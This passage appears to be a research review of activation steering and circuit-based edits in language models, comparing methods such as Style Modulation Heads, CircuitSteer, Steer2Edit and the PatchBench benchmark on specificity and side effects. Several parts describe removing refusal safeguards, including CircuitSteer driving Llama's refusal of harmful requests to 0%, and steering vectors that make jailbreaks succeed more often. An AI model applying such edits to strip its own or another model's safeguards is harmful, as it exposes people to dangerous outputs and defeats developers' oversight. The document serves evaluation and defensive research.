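Successful steering shows that the edited activation affects the output through some route, but the model may not use that route without steering, and the activation may not normally represent the value. Good controls rule out some explanations, but a direction that steers better than random directions may still work by making certain words more likely.

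The stricter test could be applied to the lying experiments. Llama-2-70B seemed to compute whether a statement was true and then reverse the result if told to lie, so a researcher could edit the representation of truth before that reversal. Given a true statement, an edit that changed what the model treats as true would change its answer from "True" to "False" when it was told to be honest, and from "False" to "True" when it was told to lie. An edit that only favoured "False" would push both answers toward "False". The lying studies don't report this test.

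Values such as security are harder to test because no rule determines what should follow from them. Researchers could still look for situations in which the value supports one choice and its usual vocabulary suggests another. For example, a user might ask whether to leave a long-established employer that is about to go bankrupt for a well-funded start-up. A model that gave more weight to security should recommend leaving, but if the steering vector only promoted cautious-sounding advice, the model would probably recommend staying.

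## Side effects and generalization of circuit-based steering

Locating a circuit could make steering narrower, even if steering works at many places in a model. An edit to the few components that produce a behaviour should leave most other behaviours alone, while a vector added to the residual stream reaches every later layer. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé call this narrowness specificity. They ask whether steering preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves closely related behaviour, and whether the model stays safe under adversarial prompts. For example, a vector that stops a model from refusing harmless questions should leave its refusals of harmful ones intact, even against prompts designed to get around them (jailbreaks).

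A weaker intervention also does less damage. Suppose method A cuts sycophancy by 40 points and lowers accuracy by 6, while method B cuts sycophancy by 10 and lowers accuracy by 1. These results don't show which method is more specific. A fair comparison strengthens B or weakens A until the two match on either the intended effect or the damage, then compares them on the other.

Three studies from 2026 report better results from steering a few selected components. None of them selected the components by activation patching, so they are better evidence about the effect of small edits than about the effect of finding the correct circuit.

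### Three heads for a persona

*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a character who expects to fail). It computed difference-in-means vectors from answers to the same questions under system prompts that encouraged or discouraged each persona.

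To find the components, Izawa and colleagues compared persona vectors at different depths. In Qwen, the persona's direction in the residual stream changed sharply after the attention block in layer 20 and then stayed much the same. In Llama, this happened at layer 14. They scored each head in that layer by how far its output pushed along the attention block's persona vector. The same three heads stood out for all six personas, and they named these Style Modulation Heads.

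Ablation supports the choice of heads. When Qwen had a system prompt to adopt the persona, zeroing the high-scoring heads in layer 20 and then in two other layers made it express the persona much less, while zeroing random heads did not. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

For the steering comparison, GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the persona and for coherence. Izawa and colleagues tried a range of strengths at each location and computed

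$$\text{score} = \text{average over } c \text{ of } \max\{\text{persona score} : \text{coherence} \ge c\}$$

with $c$ running from 80 up to a limit that every location could reach. Suppose that limit is 90, and a location gets a persona score of 70 at coherence 82 and 50 at coherence 90. The best score is 70 for the first two points of the range and 50 for the other eight, so the average is 54. This measure compares persona strength at equal coherence, so a method can't win just by steering weakly.

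Steering the three heads gave the best score in 20 of 24 comparisons. For making Qwen humorous, it scored 60.7, compared with 28.9 for steering the whole attention block's output and 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP block. For suppressing sycophancy in Llama, steering the heads scored 91.5, while steering the attention block's output or the residual stream just after it scored between 58 and 66. Steering another site scored higher when the aim was to make Llama evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. For hallucination, steering the residual stream after the attention block scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads.

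That last comparison is hard to interpret because the coherence judge is told to give a score of 100 only to answers with no hallucinations. An intervention meant to make the model hallucinate would therefore lose coherence points whenever it worked.

The comparison also doesn't include randomly chosen heads. Izawa and colleagues steered the heads of the chosen layer one at a time, and steering higher-scoring heads tended to strengthen the persona more. But they didn't measure how coherent the text stays when three other heads produce an equally strong persona, so the advantage could come partly from editing less of the model, regardless of where the edit is made.

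MMLU scores can miss severe damage to a steered model's writing. For five of the six personas, steering changed MMLU scores by at most 0.5%, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. When Qwen was prompted to be humorous and asked about recycling, stronger steering lowered its coherence score from 78.3 to 0.3, and the answer ended in long runs of the word "like". Han and colleagues chose their steering strength by limiting the loss in MMLU points, which could allow text this bad.

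### A circuit of sparse features

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, steered at several layers along a circuit of features from sparse autoencoders. Each feature has a fixed direction in the residual stream and is active on only some inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on examples with and without the behaviour, and record which features are active at four or five layers.
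2. Connect two features in neighbouring recorded layers if both are active on the same input and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10.
3. Keep up to 30 connections that appear more often when the behaviour is present.
4. Average the directions of the connected features at each layer, and add a multiple of that average while the model runs.

Two connected features are active together and point in somewhat similar directions, but one may not cause the other. Saadatinia and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria only approximate causal influence.

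CircuitSteer and eight other methods were tested on reducing toxicity (on two datasets), anger, and sycophancy, each in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A method passed a test only if it lowered the behaviour's score, a probability, by at least 0.02 and kept the text's perplexity between 0.01 and 1.5 times its normal value. CircuitSteer was the only method to pass all eight tests, with reductions of 0.034 to 0.156.

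CircuitSteer had the largest reduction in only three cases. Inference-time intervention, which steers heads chosen by probes, had the largest in four but failed in three others. In Llama, inference-time intervention lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.356 and raised perplexity by 3%, while CircuitSteer lowered the probability by 0.156 and raised perplexity by 37%. Using the circuit therefore seems to make steering more dependable across behaviours, but not more effective or less harmful on individual behaviours.

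The fluency limits also exclude text whose perplexity is slightly too high but allow text with a hundredth of the usual perplexity, even though very low perplexity often means repetition.

To test which parts of the method matter, Saadatinia and colleagues removed them one at a time. The random projection in this table replaces the trained autoencoder's features with random ones. The figures are reductions in the behaviour at a fixed strength for each model, and a dash means that perplexity went outside the limits:

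| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No alignment requirement | – | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only opposed directions | – | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random projection | – | 0.062 | – | – |
| One layer | – | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

The random projection failed in three of the four tests, which is good evidence that the trained features matter. But in the fourth, toxicity in Gemma, it achieved 83% of the full method's reduction. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that learned features, aligned directions and multiple layers are all necessary, but that holds only for sycophancy in Gemma. Dropping the alignment requirement improved the results on toxicity in Gemma, and steering a single layer worked better than steering several on sycophancy in Llama and damaged fluency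 less.

They also applied CAA, the difference-in-means method, at the same four layers in Gemma. At a coefficient of −3, CAA raised perplexity to 6.4 times its normal value, while CircuitSteer left it slightly below normal. Both methods used the same layers and coefficient in this comparison, but their effects on behavior were not matched. CAA at one layer had already reduced toxicity by 0.101, more than CircuitSteer did at four, and adding layers didn't reduce it further. Over the full range of strengths, CAA's largest reduction in toxicity was 0.232, about twice CircuitSteer's. But CAA kept perplexity within the limits at only two of seven strengths, and it never reduced sycophancy while staying within them.

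The exact circuit seems to matter little for steering. The original circuits and those found with new examples shared 77% of their combined connections for toxicity and 58% for sycophancy, but their steering vectors were nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97, and worked about equally well. When ordinary web text served as the non-toxic examples, only 7% of the connections matched the original circuit's, but steering still reduced toxicity by 0.118, compared with 0.167 for the original. Averaging many feature directions hides errors in individual connections, so steering could succeed even if much of the circuit were wrong.

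CircuitSteer's most dramatic result was cutting the share of harmful requests that Llama refused from 89% to 0%, at a coefficient of −3. But median perplexity rose from 13.4 to 35.7, a factor of 2.7, which exceeds the limit used in the main tests. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so a garbled answer could count as compliance. At a coefficient of −1, the text stayed fluent, but Llama still refused 78% of the requests.

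### Turning a vector into weight edits

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, used a steering vector to decide which weights to change. For each attention head and MLP neuron, they computed $g$, the cosine similarity between the component's average output and the steering vector for the same block. They then changed the component's output weights $W$ so that, for any input $h$, the amount it writes along the vector's direction $\hat{v}$ becomes

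$$\hat{v}\cdot W h \;\to\; \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\lVert W^{\top}\hat{v}\rVert}\right)\hat{v}\cdot W h$$

What it writes in every other direction stays the same. A positive $\lambda$ makes the component push harder in the direction it already pushes on that input, and a negative one weakens or reverses the push. The size of the edit is

$$\lambda = \text{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\beta,\; 0)}{\rho(1-\beta)}$$

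where $\rho$ limits the total amount of editing and $\beta$ controls how many components it skips. With $\rho = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a head needs a similarity above 0.16 in size to get any edit. One with $g = 0.3$ gets $\lambda = 3.5$, one with $g = 0.1$ gets nothing, and one with $g = -0.2$ gets −1.

This selection method picks components whose usual output points along the steering vector, without any patching or ablation. NeVA similarly picks value neurons by the direction of their outputs.

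In the safety tests, Sun and colleagues measured how often models refused harmful requests under two kinds of jailbreak. They also averaged the models' accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions. Their results allow several comparisons at roughly equal damage:

| Model | Held roughly equal | Refusals with steering | Refusals with Steer2Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmless requests refused (66%) | 60.5% | 88.1% |
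| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average accuracy (27–28%) | 70.5% | 88.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Average accuracy (36–38%) | 79.4% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average accuracy (76%) | 85.4% | 98.2% |

The steering in the second row is inference-time intervention, which also selects heads. The steering in the other rows adds vectors at every layer. Steer2Edit outperforms steering by a wide margin in every row, and the first row is the most convincing because it shows that the edited model isn't simply refusing everything more often.

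Even when the damage is equal, it can be large. In Llama-2-70B, the edit lowered average accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7% and accuracy on school mathematics from 48.3% to 26.9%. Milder steering of the same model achieved a 78.9% refusal rate with an average accuracy of 48.1%, a trade-off many developers would prefer. Only the Qwen model kept nearly all its ability, with average accuracy falling from 76.6% to 76.0%.

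Part of the advantage could come from tuning. Steer2Edit has three settings, which the researchers tuned for each model and task, while the steering in three of the rows has only one. Sun and colleagues also point out that components were selected separately for each method, so the comparison with inference-time intervention doesn't isolate the effect of location.

The paper tests whether editing only selected components works better than editing all of them. In the safety experiment, editing every component in proportion to its similarity reduced Mistral-7B's refusal rate and general accuracy to 0%. But in the truthfulness experiment on Gemma-2-2B, editing every component did slightly better than the selective edit on both measures. The paper doesn't report applying the same edits to randomly chosen components.

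All three studies share that omission. To show that a correct circuit reduces side effects, researchers would have to edit the components found by patching and an equal number of random ones, adjust both edits until they change the intended behaviour equally, and then compare the side effects. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues came closest when they compared ways of selecting heads, and found that random heads often did as well after tuning.

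### Damage near the target

Tests of general knowledge can also miss damage close to the behaviour a developer wanted to change. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting such damage. It uses "activation patching" to mean repairing a fault, as in a software patch, rather than copying activations between runs. The four repairs it tests are steering methods that don't locate a circuit, so the results can't show whether locating one would help, but they show what damage a narrow intervention would need to avoid.

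For each of eight models, the benchmark contains 50 harmful requests that the model answered, 400 in total. Canesse and colleagues generated 29 similar prompts for every request. Nineteen keep the harmful aim but change the wording, spelling or language. Five keep the structure but ask for something harmless, and five use the harmful words in a harmless question. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful versions and still answer the harmless ones.

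All four methods push the model toward refusal. AST adds the same vector to every prompt. CAST adds AST's vector at the same strength, but only when the prompt's activations look harmful. AdaSteer adjusts its strength to each prompt, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation that should produce almost no push on harmless prompts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Change in MMLU |
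|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | – |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 points |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 points |

CAST barely changed the model's MMLU score but made it refuse about a quarter of the harmless prompts it would otherwise have answered. Someone who tested only general knowledge would have concluded that CAST had almost no side effects.

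Canesse and colleagues tuned each method separately without trying to match their effects, but on this model AlphaSteer, AdaSteer and AST produced almost the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, so their side effects can be compared. AlphaSteer lost less than half as many harmless answers as AST. It did this by steering differently on different prompts, not by steering fewer components. Choosing when to steer may therefore reduce side effects as much as choosing where, and it doesn't require a circuit. ConVA's gate protected MMLU scores in a similar way.

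### Behaviours that share components

Steering with a correctly identified circuit can still change other behaviours, of which value leakage is a mild case, because components that serve one behaviour may also serve others. Most of the safety neurons that Chen, Wang and colleagues identified did. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* found similar overlap between refusal, jailbreaks and sycophancy in chat models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changing one of these behaviours altered the others, and the effect was often stronger in one direction than the other.

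Steering can affect behaviours well beyond the one it targets. *Steering Externalities* reports that vectors built from harmless data, for aims such as truthfulness, better reasoning or fewer refusals of harmless requests, made models easier to jailbreak, with attack success rising above 80% on standard benchmarks. A developer who steered toward truthfulness and tested only truthfulness wouldn't notice. *SteeringControl* (2025) is a benchmark designed to catch such effects by measuring other behaviours as well as the targeted one.

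When steering is used to reduce social bias, the measure of bias can itself hide a side effect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

A single bias score can improve even when the model gives stereotyped answers as often as before. Suppose a model chooses a stereotyped continuation 50% of the time, an anti-stereotyped one 35% of the time and an unrelated one 15% of the time. After steering, the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. If the score is the stereotyped share of answers, excluding unrelated ones, it falls from 59% to 53% because the model gives more anti-stereotyped answers and fewer unrelated ones.

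Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning compresses activations into fewer directions, so that a vector for one behaviour overlaps with others. The contrast between base and fine-tuned models doesn't establish this cause. If they are right, locating a component might not help much, because its output would mix the same behaviours. The result is still a reason for caution about evidence from base models, since the models people talk to are fine-tuned.

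### New prompts and new models

An intervention can generalize to new prompts in the same model, but only the procedure for finding components can carry over to a separately trained model.

Steer2Edit has some of the better evidence on generalization to new prompts. Sun and colleagues computed their truthfulness vectors from TruthfulQA, where the edit raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 40.3% to 53.1%. On Expert-FACTOR, a different test of factual accuracy, the model's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 54.2%. They also repeated the edit after a second judge model relabelled the answers used to build the vectors. The two sets of labels matched on 83.8% of the answers, and the new edit reached 50.6% on TruthfulQA without further tuning.

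Sycophancy seems more sensitive to the choice of examples. CircuitSteer's sycophancy circuit came from multiple-choice questions in which the user states a view. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the non-sycophantic examples with encyclopedia articles or web text, the method no longer reduced sycophancy. With new examples from the same domain, it reduced sycophancy by only 0.014, a fifth of the original effect. Haiku-based steering also transferred poorly in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' experiments.

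The persona heads haven't been tested as rigorously. Izawa and colleagues evaluated them on 20 new questions but reused the system prompts from which they had computed the vectors. The heads might respond more to these instructions than to the persona itself, as Han and colleagues found for part of their prompted value vectors. However, ablating the heads in layer 20 didn't lower Qwen's score on an instruction-following test.

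Results across models are mixed. Izawa and colleagues found similar heads in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, but these were spread over several attention layers instead of concentrated in one, so a method that searches a single layer would miss some of them. CircuitSteer worked on Qwen3.5-27B with the same thresholds and reduced toxicity more than multi-layer CAA at three of four steering strengths, though by at most 0.043. The best settings for Steer2Edit were similar in the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but the larger model lost much of its ability.

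PatchBench suggests that a method's side effects may not carry over from one model to another. In the four smaller models, AlphaSteer answered more of the harmless prompts than AST did. In Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, it answered fewer, 74.8% compared with AST's 94.5%. AlphaSteer also had a stronger effect on that model, refusing 79.7% of harmful prompts compared with AST's 62.5%, so its lower answer rate doesn't show that it had become less precise. A developer would still need to measure the trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones again for each new model.

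### Practical limits on deployment

Changing activations while a model runs complicates the systems companies use to serve models quickly. Steer2Edit avoids this by editing the weights, which then run like any others. CircuitSteer adds only a few stored vectors while the model runs, but finding the circuit requires sparse autoencoders at several layers. Saadatinia and colleagues say that public sets of these autoencoders are available only for models of up to 27 billion parameters, so outside researchers can't yet apply the method to larger models without training their own autoencoders.

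Anyone with access to a model's weights can also use these methods to remove its safeguards. CircuitSteer did this deliberately in its refusal experiment, and Sun and colleagues warn that people could redistribute edited models without saying what they changed. Tests of a steered model therefore need to cover its original safeguards as well as the behaviours its developer meant to change.
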